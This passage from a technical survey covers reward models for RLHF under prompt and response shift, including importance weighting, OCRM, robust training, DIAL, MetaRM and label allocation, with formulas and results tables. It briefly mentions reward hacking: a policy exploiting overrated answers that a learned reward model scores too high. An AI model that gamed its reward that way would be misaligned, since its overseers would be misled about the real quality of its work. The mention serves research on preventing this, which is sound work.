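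Training a reward model with a loss that has a different tail would change what its score gaps mean. The best policy under a KL penalty depends on the size of those gaps, so the developer would have to recalibrate the scores before RL.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, are more pessimistic. They prove that for linear models with more parameters than examples and a squared loss, any reweighting scheme that drives the training error to zero ends with the same parameters as unweighted training, even if the weights change during training. The result holds approximately for very wide neural networks. Regularization helps only if it is strong enough to make the fit to the training data noticeably worse. They suggest new loss functions as one possible way forward, which leaves room for the proposal from Wang and colleagues.

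Reward model training usually stops long before these limits. Developers often make a single pass through the comparisons, and accuracy on familiar prompts is typically closer to 75% than 100%. In their most relevant experiment, Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognize paraphrases. BERT usually needs three or four passes, but the predictions of the most heavily weighted models took more than 100 to settle. Weights should therefore still affect a reward model trained for one pass, but have less effect on one trained for many.

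Weighting is safer still when only a small part of the model is trained. A developer could freeze the network and refit only the final scoring layer with weights, as Holstege and colleagues did for other tasks. A layer that small cannot fit every comparison, so the weights determine which errors it makes. Discarding data also works in large networks. Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples of one class clearly changed the predictions, and that weighting the loss to compensate did not reverse the change. Wang and colleagues found that discarding surplus data was a strong baseline.

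### Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, applies importance weighting to reward models, but its target is response shift. The method (OCRM) begins as ordinary RLHF with PPO, using labelled pairs of answers from a fine-tuned model $\pi^1$. After 100,000 training samples, OCRM pauses and retrains the reward model on the original pairs, with new weights that favour answers the current policy $\pi^i$ is likely to write:

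$$w(x,y_w,y_l) = \frac{\pi^i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi^i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi^1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi^1(y_l\mid x)}.$$

PPO then resumes with the new reward model. The KL penalty measures distance from $\pi^i$ instead of $\pi^1$, because the reward model should be most accurate near $\pi^i$. OCRM also resets the value model and the optimizer. The procedure runs for two or three rounds and needs no further labels.

In a toy problem with two-dimensional answers and a reward model with only four hidden units, OCRM with the full weights came close to the best policy in three rounds, while ordinary PPO stalled. For language models, the ratios are products over every token in both answers and vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues used a relative ratio, with a mixture of 90% old and 10% new answers, and raised it to the power 0.001.

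They tested OCRM on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot requests from the AlpacaFarm collection, using Pythia and Qwen 2.5 models. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, rather than people, labelled the training pairs and judged the results. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the policy's answer beat a reference answer.

| Task and policy | Before RL | PPO | OCRM, two rounds | OCRM, three rounds |
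|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B (GRPO) | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

OCRM beat PPO in every case, by more on summaries than on chat. With GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% with three rounds of OCRM. A run of five rounds reached 74.9%, only half a percentage point above the result after four. Three rounds took 653 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 549 for PPO, and slightly reduced the variety of the answers.

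The ablations suggest that the weights contributed little. In one set of runs on summaries, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. Each figure comes from a single run, and elsewhere, results for the same method varied by about two to three points between runs. Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, but less than OCRM did.

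With these settings, no weight can exceed 1.002, and a pair that the new policy is $e^{100}$ times less likely to generate still has a weight of about 0.9. The retrained reward model therefore had almost the same training data as the original. Larger exponents, up to 0.03, gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3% with no clear trend, compared with 64.4% for PPO. The ablations do not include a reward model retrained with equal weights, which would show how much of the gain comes from retraining alone.

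### Applying the correction to prompts

OCRM's weight has no factor for the prompt, because the prompt distribution is the same in both stages and cancels. If the prompts differ too, the full weight for a labelled pair is

$$\frac{\rho(x)}{\rho_{\text{label}}(x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{data}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The same weighted loss and theory apply here. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, as the number of labels grows, the weighted reward model approaches the best one in its class for the new distribution. Their error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, which would be 8 in the three-category example.

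Some parts of the correction are easier for prompts. The RL prompts are fixed, so the developer can weight the labelled set once and train a single reward model. At least when the weights come from a coarse description of the prompts, they are also smaller and need far less flattening. An exponent of 0.001 would flatten the weight of 8 to 1.002, and the reward model would be practically the same as one trained without weights.

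Other parts of OCRM are harder to apply to prompts. The developer can calculate the probability of any answer exactly from the language model, but has to estimate the ratio for prompts. The answer ratio is also always finite, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability, but a labelled set can lack a whole category of prompts. Moving the KL reference, which seems to account for much of OCRM's gain, has no counterpart for prompts.

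### Evidence from reweighted preference data

No published experiment appears to weight a reward model's training pairs by the density ratio of their prompts and measure the model's accuracy on the RL prompts. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, where they adapted general preference data to technical subjects. They trained on 155,577 votes by users of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Their target was 6,796 preference pairs in mathematics, science and coding, and they kept another 6,796 for testing.

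Their method learns the weights from labelled target pairs. It starts with equal weights, trains a reward model, and calculates how a small change in each training example's weight would change the trained model's loss on the target pairs. It then adjusts the weights and repeats. For a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters, weighting lowered the test loss from 0.663 to 0.557. Random guessing gives 0.693, so without weighting the model had learned little about technical answers from the general votes. In a separate comparison, learned weights reached a loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best of three methods that kept only the most useful examples.

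Driss and colleagues also made the weight a function of embeddings of the prompt and both answers. They learned this function with the 0.5-billion-parameter model and used it to train models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for a single pass. The weighted models beat the unweighted ones at every size, even when most of the training pairs were new to the weighting function. This is good evidence that weights can affect large reward models under normal training conditions.

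It is weaker evidence for density ratios. The Arena votes came from ordinary users, while the target labels came from experts or automatic checks, so some of the gain may come from giving less weight to careless votes. The weights also depend on the answers, whereas a density ratio would give the same weight to careful and careless votes on the same prompt.

Their theoretical analysis includes a case of pure covariate shift, in which every label is correct. In a linear model with more parameters than examples, training on the right subset of the data reduces the error on the target to zero, while training on everything and then fine-tuning on the target pairs does not. This is compatible with the results of Zhai and colleagues, because dropping an example removes a constraint on the final model that would remain if the example kept even a small positive weight.

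Learning the weights requires labelled target pairs, but a few hundred may be enough. Driss and colleagues tried different ways of dividing each budget of technical pairs between setting the weights and training, and tested each split on new technical pairs. At every budget, they got the lowest loss by using 250 pairs to set the weights and adding the rest to the training data. A developer who can collect a few hundred labels on RL prompts could therefore learn weights from them instead of estimating a density ratio, although Driss and colleagues did not compare the two approaches.

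## Robust training and adaptation without new labels

Density-ratio weights prepare a reward model for one known set of RL prompts. Robust training prepares it for every distribution within a chosen distance of the labelled data, so it needs no information about the RL prompts. Adaptation methods change how the reward model represents or scores unfamiliar requests, using the RL prompts and unlabelled answers to them. Neither robust training nor adaptation requires new preference labels.

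### The worst case within a radius

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, trained reward models to minimize the highest average loss that any nearby distribution could produce:

$$\min_{r}\;\max_{D:\;d_{\text{TV}}(D,\,D_{\text{label}})\le\kappa}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

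Here $D_{\text{label}}$ is the distribution of labelled comparisons and $\kappa$ is the radius. The total-variation distance $d_{\text{TV}}$ is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which equals the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the three-category example, the distance between the labelled prompts and the RL prompts is $\tfrac12(0.40+0.05+0.35)=0.40$. With a radius of 0.4, the loss on the RL prompts cannot exceed the robust loss. A radius of 0.2 gives no such guarantee, because the share of mathematics can then rise from 5% to at most 25%, and it is 40% in the RL prompts.

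Training approximates the worst case within each minibatch. The algorithm gives every pair equal weight and computes its loss. It then moves a total weight equal to the radius $\kappa$ from the pairs with the lowest losses to the pair with the highest loss, and updates the reward model with the weighted gradient. In a batch of 16 with a radius of 0.2, the three easiest pairs lose all their weight and the hardest pair carries 26% of the total, about four times its initial share. At a radius of 0.4, it carries 46%.

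For linear reward models, Mandal and colleagues proved that this procedure approaches the best robust solution if the batches are large enough. The worst-case loss in a batch of $n$ pairs can differ from the true one by order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, which shrinks slowly as the batch grows. For neural networks, they expect the procedure to converge only to a point where the gradient is zero. Like density-ratio weights, the robust weights cannot compensate for a category with no labels.

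The radius applies to whole comparisons, including the answers and the annotator's choice, so the worst case can change people's preferences as well as the prompts. Where annotators disagree, this reduces the gap between the answers' scores. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer the first of two answers. Ordinary training scores that answer $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ points higher. With a radius of 0.2, only 55% prefer it in the worst case, and the best gap is 0.20 points. At a radius of 0.25 or more, the worst case can reach an even split, and the best gap is zero. A larger radius protects against more distributions by shrinking the score gaps, until the reward model gives every answer the same score and has a loss of $\log 2$ on any data.

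Restricting the worst case to prompts would avoid this problem but require averaging the loss over several comparisons for each prompt. Most preference datasets have only one pair per prompt, so a high loss could come from either an unfamiliar kind of request or a mistaken label, and robust training gives extra weight to both.

### Gains and losses by task

Mandal and colleagues trained reward models from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2b-it on 400,000 pairs from the public Unified-Feedback collection. The table shows the models' RewardBench accuracy, averaged over five runs.

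| Radius | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 96.5% | 45.0% | 81.0% | 66.8% | 72.3% |
| 0.1 | 96.6% | 44.3% | 80.8% | 68.9% | 72.7% |
| 0.2 | 97.1% | 42.5% | 80.9% | 71.4% | 72.9% |
| 0.4 | 87.2% | 33.5% | 71.2% | 52.1% | 61.0% |
| 1.0 | 60.6% | 32.3% | 48.2% | 44.7% | 46.4% |

At a radius of 0.2, reasoning accuracy rose by 4.6 points, but the two accuracies being compared had standard errors of 1.8 and 1.6. Accuracy on hard chat fell by 2.5 points, a smaller but statistically clearer change, with standard errors of only 0.4 and 0.6. The average rose by 0.6 points, about as much as the uncertainty in the difference. Mandal and colleagues also picked 0.2 as the best radius from these same results, which a developer without labels for the RL prompts could not do.

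In a separate single run, the reasoning gain came mainly from the one mathematical subset, where accuracy rose from 47.7% to 61.7%. Five of the six programming subsets changed by less than 2 points. Mandal and colleagues say it is not clear in advance why robust training should help with reasoning. Their single runs conflict with the averages at large radii. One run at a radius of 0.4 reached 74.6% overall, whereas the five-run average was 61.0% with a standard error of 4.0.

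The gains did not carry over to a larger model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose average accuracy was 79.3% after ordinary training, 77.6% at a radius of 0.1 and 78.8% at 0.2. With the Gemma model, results on two further test sets were mixed. A radius of 0.2 lowered accuracy on HHH Alignment from 83.3% to 82.4% and raised it on MT-Bench from 72.7% to 72.9%. When Mandal and colleagues removed HH-RLHF from the training data, the same radius raised accuracy on HHH from 78.2% to 80.6% but lowered it on MT-Bench from 75.8% to 74.4%. All these tests change the answers as well as the prompts, and some probably change the labelling rule too, so they do not measure protection against prompt shift alone.

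A robust version of DPO gave more consistent improvements. With the Mistral model and a radius of 0.4, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 80.6% on HHH and from 67.7% to 72.1% on MT-Bench. It also rose from 69.5% to 71.5% on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs, where there was no distribution shift, so part of the benefit may be a better fit to preferences in general.

### Why robust policy training misses overrated answers

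Mandal and colleagues also made the RL stage robust. The policy maximizes its score on the least favourable distribution of prompts within the radius:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{D:\;d_{\text{TV}}(D,\,\rho)\le\kappa}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\hat r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat r$ is the learned reward. In each batch, the algorithm samples an answer to every prompt and moves weight to the prompts with the lowest penalized scores.

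The algorithm gives more weight to prompts on which the policy's answers get low scores from the reward model. Suppose the policy's answers to a familiar prompt have a true quality of 0.6 and score 0.6, while its answers to an unfamiliar prompt have a true quality of 0.3 but score 0.9. The algorithm moves weight to the familiar prompt, although the policy does worse on the unfamiliar one. Like Pre-PPO's selection of low-scoring prompts, this may slow reward hacking, but it does not detect that the overrated answers are poor.

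The weights also depend on the undetermined constant $c(x)$, since raising it can move a prompt out of the group that receives extra weight. The robust stage therefore compares prompts using a part of the score that the Bradley–Terry loss does not train.

In their experiments, Mandal and colleagues used 5,000 Unified-Feedback examples and multiplied PPO's advantages by the robust weights. They measured a policy's accuracy by how often it gave the preferred answer in a test pair a higher probability than the rejected one. For the Gemma model with a radius of 0.1, accuracy rose from 66.9% to 68.1% on HHH and from 59.9% to 61.6% on MT-Bench. Most other radii changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. Each robust policy was also trained with a robust reward model of the same radius, so the results do not show how much each stage contributed. This accuracy is also weak evidence of the quality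 of the answers that the policy writes itself.

Later methods apply robustness only to the policy objective. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) divides each answer into spans and gives more weight to spans with a high policy loss. Compared with the same method without robust weights, accuracy rose by 4.4 points on MATH-500 and by 2.7 points on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, where the resulting 40.54% only equalled supervised fine-tuning. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) trains the policy so that differences in its log-probabilities between two answers match the differences in reward. The constant $c(x)$ cancels in those differences, which avoids one problem with the approach of Mandal and colleagues, but a reward model that ranks the answers wrongly still sets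 the wrong target. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by difficulty, using correctness or a verifier's signals. Because this method does not depend on a preference-trained reward model, its low rewards are a better guide to poor performance.

### Domain-invariant reward models

Unlabelled RL prompts contain information that a fixed radius does not use. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses such data to make the reward model represent labelled and unlabelled domains in the same way. Its method, DIAL, adds two small output heads to a language model. One produces the reward, and the other, the domain critic, produces a number that should differ as much as possible between the two domains.

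The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of embeddings, which is the smallest average distance that one set would have to move to match the other:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\sup_{\|f\|_L\le 1}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}[f(z)]-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}[f(z)].$$

The function $f$ may not change faster than its input, and a penalty on the critic's gradient approximately enforces this limit. The distance remains useful when the two sets do not overlap, as with English and Korean text, whereas a density ratio would be infinite.

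Each training step first adjusts the critic to separate the domains, with the language model fixed. The critic then stays fixed while the language model changes its embeddings to reduce the measured distance. At the same time, the language model and the reward head learn from the labelled pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. If training succeeds, the critic can no longer distinguish the domains, but the reward head can still separate good answers from bad ones.

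Wu and Choudhury justify the method with a bound on the error in the target domain:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}\le\epsilon_{\text{source}}+\tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1,$$

where $K$ limits how steeply the reward can change. They assume that one true reward function applies in both domains. For embeddings, the bound also needs preferred answers in one domain to lie near preferred answers in the other, which the critic does not check because it compares all answers together. Suppose each embedding is a single number. In the source domain, preferred answers are at +1 and rejected ones at −1, while in the target domain the positions are reversed. The pooled distributions are identical, so $W_1$ is zero, yet a reward that ranks every source pair correctly ranks every target pair wrongly.

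Wu and Choudhury tested four kinds of transfer with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The table compares DIAL with a reward model trained only on source labels and one trained on target labels. The first three rows give average accuracy, and the last gives the rank correlation with human scores.

| Transfer | What changes | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | Prompts and answers | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
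| Formal rewrites to original Reddit posts | Prompts and answers | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten safety examples to the full collection | Neither | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Parts of student essays to whole essays | Prompts and answers | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

The language experiment is the most favourable to DIAL, which matched a reward model trained on target labels. Merely training on text in the target language did not help, and that baseline averaged about 61.7%. But the target data were machine translations from the same Reddit collection, so the language changed while the subjects and preferences stayed the same. A developer would want invariance to language in that situation.

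The essay experiment is harder, and DIAL closed little of the gap. A simpler method, which adds a text-generation loss on the preferred source answers, had a slightly better rank correlation (0.562). The labelling rule had probably also changed, since one collection rated parts of an argument and the other scored complete essays. The safety experiment tests learning from very few labels, because its ten examples came from the same distribution as the test data.

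Wu and Choudhury also used DIAL during PPO, treating each new set of policy answers as the target domain. The policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. This experiment tested adaptation to response shift only. None of the five changed the prompts without also changing the answers, and none evaluated a policy trained on a new domain of prompts.

### MetaRM

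MetaRM also uses unlabelled answers, but it looks at the gaps between their scores. Dou, Liu and colleagues, in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, observed that a reward model's scores for different answers to one prompt move closer together as the policy changes. They measure the spread over $k$ sampled answers with what they call the difference loss, although training raises it:

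$$J_\phi=\frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\big(|r_\phi(x,y_i)-r_\phi(x,y_j)|\big).$$

With five answers per prompt, as in the experiments, $J_\phi$ is 0.4 when all the scores are equal and approaches 0.8 as the gaps grow. At each training step, the algorithm makes a temporary change to the reward model's parameters that raises $J_\phi$ on the new answers. It then computes the ordinary Bradley–Terry gradient on labelled pairs at the temporary parameters, and applies that gradient to the original ones:

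$$\phi'=\phi+\eta\,\nabla J_\phi,\qquad \phi_{\text{new}}=\phi-\alpha\,\nabla L(\phi').$$

This is a form of meta-learning, in which a trial update on one task guides learning on another. Dou and colleagues say it makes the reward model learn more from labelled pairs that also help to separate the new answers. With the logistic loss, the opposite seems to happen, at least for a linear reward model. A pair with a score gap of 1 has a gradient weight of $\sigma(-1)\approx0.27$. If the trial update widens the gap to 1.5, the weight falls to 0.18, and if it narrows the gap to 0.5, the weight rises to 0.38. Pairs that conflict with the trial update therefore gain influence. Dou and colleagues did measure wider score gaps after training, so the method may work for a reason missing from their derivation.

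Raising $J_\phi$ widens the gaps between scores but does not necessarily make them more accurate, because $J_\phi$ does not depend on which answer is better. If the reward model scores a good answer 0.4 and a bad one 0.5, raising $J_\phi$ pushes the scores further apart in the wrong order. Only the labelled pairs can correct the order, and they come from the old distribution.

Most of the experiments concern response shift. Using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, Dou and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers to the original prompts from the latest policy, retrained the reward model with MetaRM and ran PPO again. On helpfulness prompts from HH-RLHF, the best policy won 65% of comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 5%, as judged by GPT-4. They report no run that continued ordinary PPO for as many rounds, so extra training may explain part of the gain. Changing $\eta$ tenfold barely affected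 the results, so the contribution of the temporary step is also uncertain.

Another experiment changed both the prompts and the answers. The policy answered helpfulness prompts from the OpenAssistant collection and safety prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, and MetaRM used those answers without preference labels.

| Comparison | Prompts | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRM against ordinary PPO | Helpfulness | 39% | 43% | 18% |
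| MetaRM against ordinary PPO | Safety | 40% | 34% | 26% |
| MetaRM against the fine-tuned model | Helpfulness | 48% | 41% | 11% |
| MetaRM against the fine-tuned model | Safety | 52% | 35% | 13% |

With 100 prompts per test, the advantage over PPO is fairly clear for helpfulness but could be due to chance for safety. Dou and colleagues measured the reward model's accuracy only on the original kind of preference data, where MetaRM barely changed it. PKU-SafeRLHF includes human preferences, so they could also have tested whether the wider score gaps on its prompts favored the responses people preferred.

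When the process was repeated, quality fell after three rounds for dialogue and four for summaries. *MetaRM* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, notes that rewards kept rising in the fourth round of dialogue training, and that GPT-4 or human judges were still needed to decide when to stop. A developer can therefore adapt the reward model without new labels, but cannot use the reward model's scores to confirm that the adaptation worked.

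### When invariance removes necessary information

Making domains indistinguishable helps when they differ only in ways that should not affect the judgement, such as language or spelling. It does harm when the right standard depends on the domain, since jokes may improve a birthday message but spoil a legal letter. A reward model that receives the whole prompt can learn both preferences under a single labelling rule. If training removes the difference between messages and letters from its embeddings, the reward head must score jokes the same way in both. Covariate shift then resembles a change in people's preferences, as it does for a reward model that does not use the prompt.

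A change in the mix of prompts can cause similar damage. In the three-category example, mathematics makes up 5% of the labelled prompts and 40% of the RL prompts. If the embeddings of the two sets matched exactly, at most 5% of the RL prompts could be mathematical prompts that share embeddings with labelled mathematics. The remaining mathematical prompts, at least 35% of the RL set, would share embeddings with labelled chat or code, and the reward model would score them as chat or code. Weighting the categories to the same proportions in both sets before alignment would remove this conflict, but DIAL aligns the sets without this weighting.

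Wu and Choudhury describe a related failure in an odd-one-out puzzle, where the odd item is a vegetable among fruits in the source task and a fruit among vegetables in the target task. A reward model could align the two sets of embeddings and learn to choose whatever is not a fruit, which is right in every source puzzle and wrong in every target puzzle. They suggest using more varied target data. In their experiments with several food categories, DIAL learned to find the odd item, while the model trained only on source labels often did no better than chance.

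Unlabelled data alone cannot show whether invariance is appropriate. Suppose two groups of users send the same prompts and receive the same answers but have opposite preferences. Given the same source labels, any method in this section would train the same reward model for both groups, and that model would be wrong for at least one of them. The problem is realistic, because *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) lists "implicit preference criteria", along with style and topic, among the things that can change between a labelled domain and an unlabelled one.

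A few labelled comparisons from the target domain could distinguish the two groups. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) trains a transformer to infer a new domain's preferences from a small set of such comparisons, without retraining for each domain. A standard transformer remained biased even in the theoretical limit, but adapted successfully when the input also included how long people took to choose.

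## Choosing which prompts to label

When a category has no labels, the developer has to decide which prompts to send to annotators to get them. Dividing the labels sensibly among broad kinds of prompt provides much of the available gain. Methods that pick individual prompts and answer pairs can add to it, but their results are less consistent.

### Dividing a label budget among categories

Suppose the reward model's mean squared error on category $k$ is $a/n_k$, where $n_k$ is the number of labels in that category and $a$ is the same for all categories. This is the usual rate for a correctly specified model with a fixed number of parameters. Suppose also that labels in one category teach the model nothing about another. If the developer has $N$ labels and gives category $k$ a share $s_k$ of them, the error on the RL prompts is

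$$\sum_k \rho_k\,\frac{a}{N s_k} = \frac{a}{N}\sum_k \frac{\rho_k}{s_k},$$

where $\rho_k$ is the category's share of the RL prompts. One more label in category $k$ lowers this error by about $a\rho_k/n_k^2$. At the best allocation an extra label is worth the same everywhere, so $n_k$ must be proportional to $\sqrt{\rho_k}$. For the three-category example, the sum on the right comes to the following.

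| Labelling plan | Chat | Code | Mathematics | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old labelled mix | 70% | 25% | 5% | 9.63 |
| RL mix | 30% | 30% | 40% | 3.00 |
| Best mix | 31.7% | 31.7% | 36.6% | 2.99 |

The old mix needs 3.2 times as many labels as the RL mix to reach the same error, while the best mix needs almost as many as the RL mix. When labels follow the RL mix, every term in the sum is 1, so the factor equals the number of categories. The lowest possible factor is $(\sum_k\sqrt{\rho_k})^2$, which is close to the number of categories whenever the RL shares are similar. If the RL mix were 98% chat and 1% each of code and mathematics, the best mix would give the two rare categories 8.4% of the labels each, and its factor would be 1.42. Matching the RL mix would then take about twice as many labels as necessary.

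A held-out test on the labelled prompts would not show any of this, because the labelled shares replace the RL shares in the numerator, which makes the factor 3 for every plan in the table.

Differences in difficulty matter more. If the error in category $k$ is $a_k/n_k$, the best number of labels is proportional to $\sqrt{\rho_k a_k}$. Suppose that, for the same number of labels, mathematics has nine times the squared error of chat or code. Matching the RL mix gives a factor of 11.0, while the best plan spends 63% of the labels on mathematics and gives 8.96, so matching needs 23% more labels to reach the same error. If a label in category $k$ costs $c_k$, the best number is proportional to $\sqrt{\rho_k a_k/c_k}$, so quadrupling the price of a mathematics label halves the best number of mathematics labels relative to the other categories. $a_k$ should include only error that more labels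 can reduce, which excludes error from annotators' lack of knowledge.

Most developers already have some labels. With 10,000 in the old proportions and money for 5,000 more, the best plan is to buy about 1,200 in code, 3,800 in mathematics and none in chat, because chat already has more than its best share of the 15,000 total. This cuts the error on the RL prompts by 77%, compared with 72% if the 5,000 are bought in the RL mix and 33% if they are bought in the old proportions.

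Tang and colleagues also advise collecting preferences closer to the distribution the policy produces, but they do not derive an allocation rule. The square-root rule depends on how fast error is assumed to fall. If error falls more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{n_k}$, the best share is proportional to $\rho_k^{2/3}$, which is even closer to the RL mix.

### Scoring individual comparisons

The reward model is accurate on some prompts in a category such as mathematics but not on others. Active data collection scores each candidate comparison with a formula called an acquisition rule and sends the highest-scoring ones to annotators.

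Uncertainty sampling, the simplest rule, picks comparisons for which the reward model's predicted preference $p$ is closest to 50%, where the entropy $H(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ is greatest. However, a prediction of 50% can have two causes. The reward model may not have learned to judge answers to that prompt, in which case a label is useful, or people may be split between the answers, in which case another label is nearly random. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators in this field typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time, so even splits are common.

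Expected information gain separates the two causes. The developer trains an ensemble of $K$ reward models that all fit the existing labels, and scores a comparison by

$$U = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k).$$

In Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), the score is zero if two models both predict 50%. If one predicts 90% and the other 10%, the average prediction is still 50%, but the score is 0.37 out of a maximum of 0.69, because a label would show which model is wrong.

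Optimal experimental design starts from the uncertainty in the reward model's parameters. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply it to the last layer of a reward model, treating the layer's inputs as fixed features. As in the earlier discussion of feature coverage, let $z$ be the difference between the features of two answers. The information in a set of labelled comparisons is then

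$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i z_i^\top,$$

and the variance of the predicted score gap for a new comparison is approximately $z^\top\mathcal{I}^{-1}z$. D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of $\mathcal{I}$, which shrinks the volume of the region where the true parameters probably lie. A-optimal design minimizes the sum of the parameters' variances. G-optimal design minimizes the largest variance of any predicted gap in a chosen set of comparisons.

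The factor $p(1-p)$ is larger when people are more evenly split between the two answers, and $z_i z_i^\top$ is larger when the answers differ more. Both are seldom large at once, because when two answers are very different, one is usually clearly better. With a single feature, a comparison whose true gap is $t$ points contributes information in proportion to $t^2\,p(1-p)$. This is greatest at a gap of about 2.4 points, where people choose the better answer 92% of the time. A comparison between two nearly identical answers contributes almost no information, even though people are about equally likely to choose either one.

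### Designing for the RL prompts

The D- and A-optimal criteria don't depend on which prompts RL will use. Suppose the features only indicate a prompt's category and all contests are equally close. Both criteria then give every category in the candidate pool the same number of labels, and so does G-optimal design if its chosen set is the whole pool. This does no harm in the three-category example, because equal thirds also have an error factor of 3.00. But if the pool had ten categories and RL used only three of them, 70% of the labels would go to the other seven, and the factor would be 10.

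A criterion aimed at the RL prompts minimizes the average variance of the score gaps that matter there:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[z^\top\mathcal{I}^{-1}z\big] = \mathrm{tr}\big(\mathcal{I}^{-1}M\big), \qquad M = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[z z^\top\big].$$

Here $z$ compares two answers that the policy writes to the same RL prompt. Statisticians call these designs I-optimal or V-optimal. The developer can estimate $M$ without labels by sampling pairs of answers to the RL prompts and averaging $zz^\top$. If the features only indicate the category, the criterion reduces, up to a constant, to $\sum_k\rho_k/n_k$, the objective in the allocation problem above.

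For a single new comparison with $v = p(1-p)$, the reduction in average variance is

$$\frac{v\;z^\top\mathcal{I}^{-1}M\,\mathcal{I}^{-1}z}{1+v\;z^\top\mathcal{I}^{-1}z}.$$

D-optimal design would rank the same comparison by $v\,z^\top\mathcal{I}^{-1}z$ alone. The two criteria differ most on outliers. A garbled prompt may have features unlike anything in the labelled set, so its variance is large and D-optimal design selects it. If the RL prompts contain nothing similar, $M$ is close to zero in that direction and the target-aware criterion gives the comparison a low score. Shen and colleagues chose D-optimality partly because it does not require the developer to specify which comparisons to predict. This is convenient when the future use is unknown, but a developer who has already assembled the RL prompts knows how the reward model will be used.

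Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, also object to D- and G-optimal design because both use the width of the confidence interval for a score gap and ignore its position. Suppose the reward model estimates one gap as 3 points, give or take 2, and another as 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first interval is wider, but it lies entirely above zero, so it already shows which answer the model should rank higher. The second runs from −0.3 to 0.7, so either answer could be better. Their greedy rule subtracts the size of the estimated gap from the interval's half-width and picks the comparison with the largest result. The result is −1 for the first comparison and 0.3 for the second, so the rule prefers the second.

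In theory, the greedy rule can need far fewer labels than a G-optimal rule. Zhao and Jun analyse a problem with $d$ unrelated comparisons, where one has a small gap $\epsilon$ and the rest have a gap of 1. To rank every pair correctly, a G-optimal rule needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, while the greedy rule needs on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 comparisons and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the G-optimal rule needs about 10,000 labels and the greedy rule about 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also report better label efficiency than existing methods on real preference data.

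Their goal is to order every pair in the pool correctly, however rarely the policy would encounter it. Misordering a near-tie also does the policy little harm, since the two answers are almost equally good. The exception is GRPO with two answers per prompt, where only the order matters, so the greedy rule suits it better.

### One collection loop in full

Melo and colleagues designed BAL-PM, a method that chooses prompts and answer pairs together. They tested it on OpenAI's comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, revealing each human label only when the method selected that comparison. The pool held about 93,000 comparisons on roughly 14,000 distinct posts.

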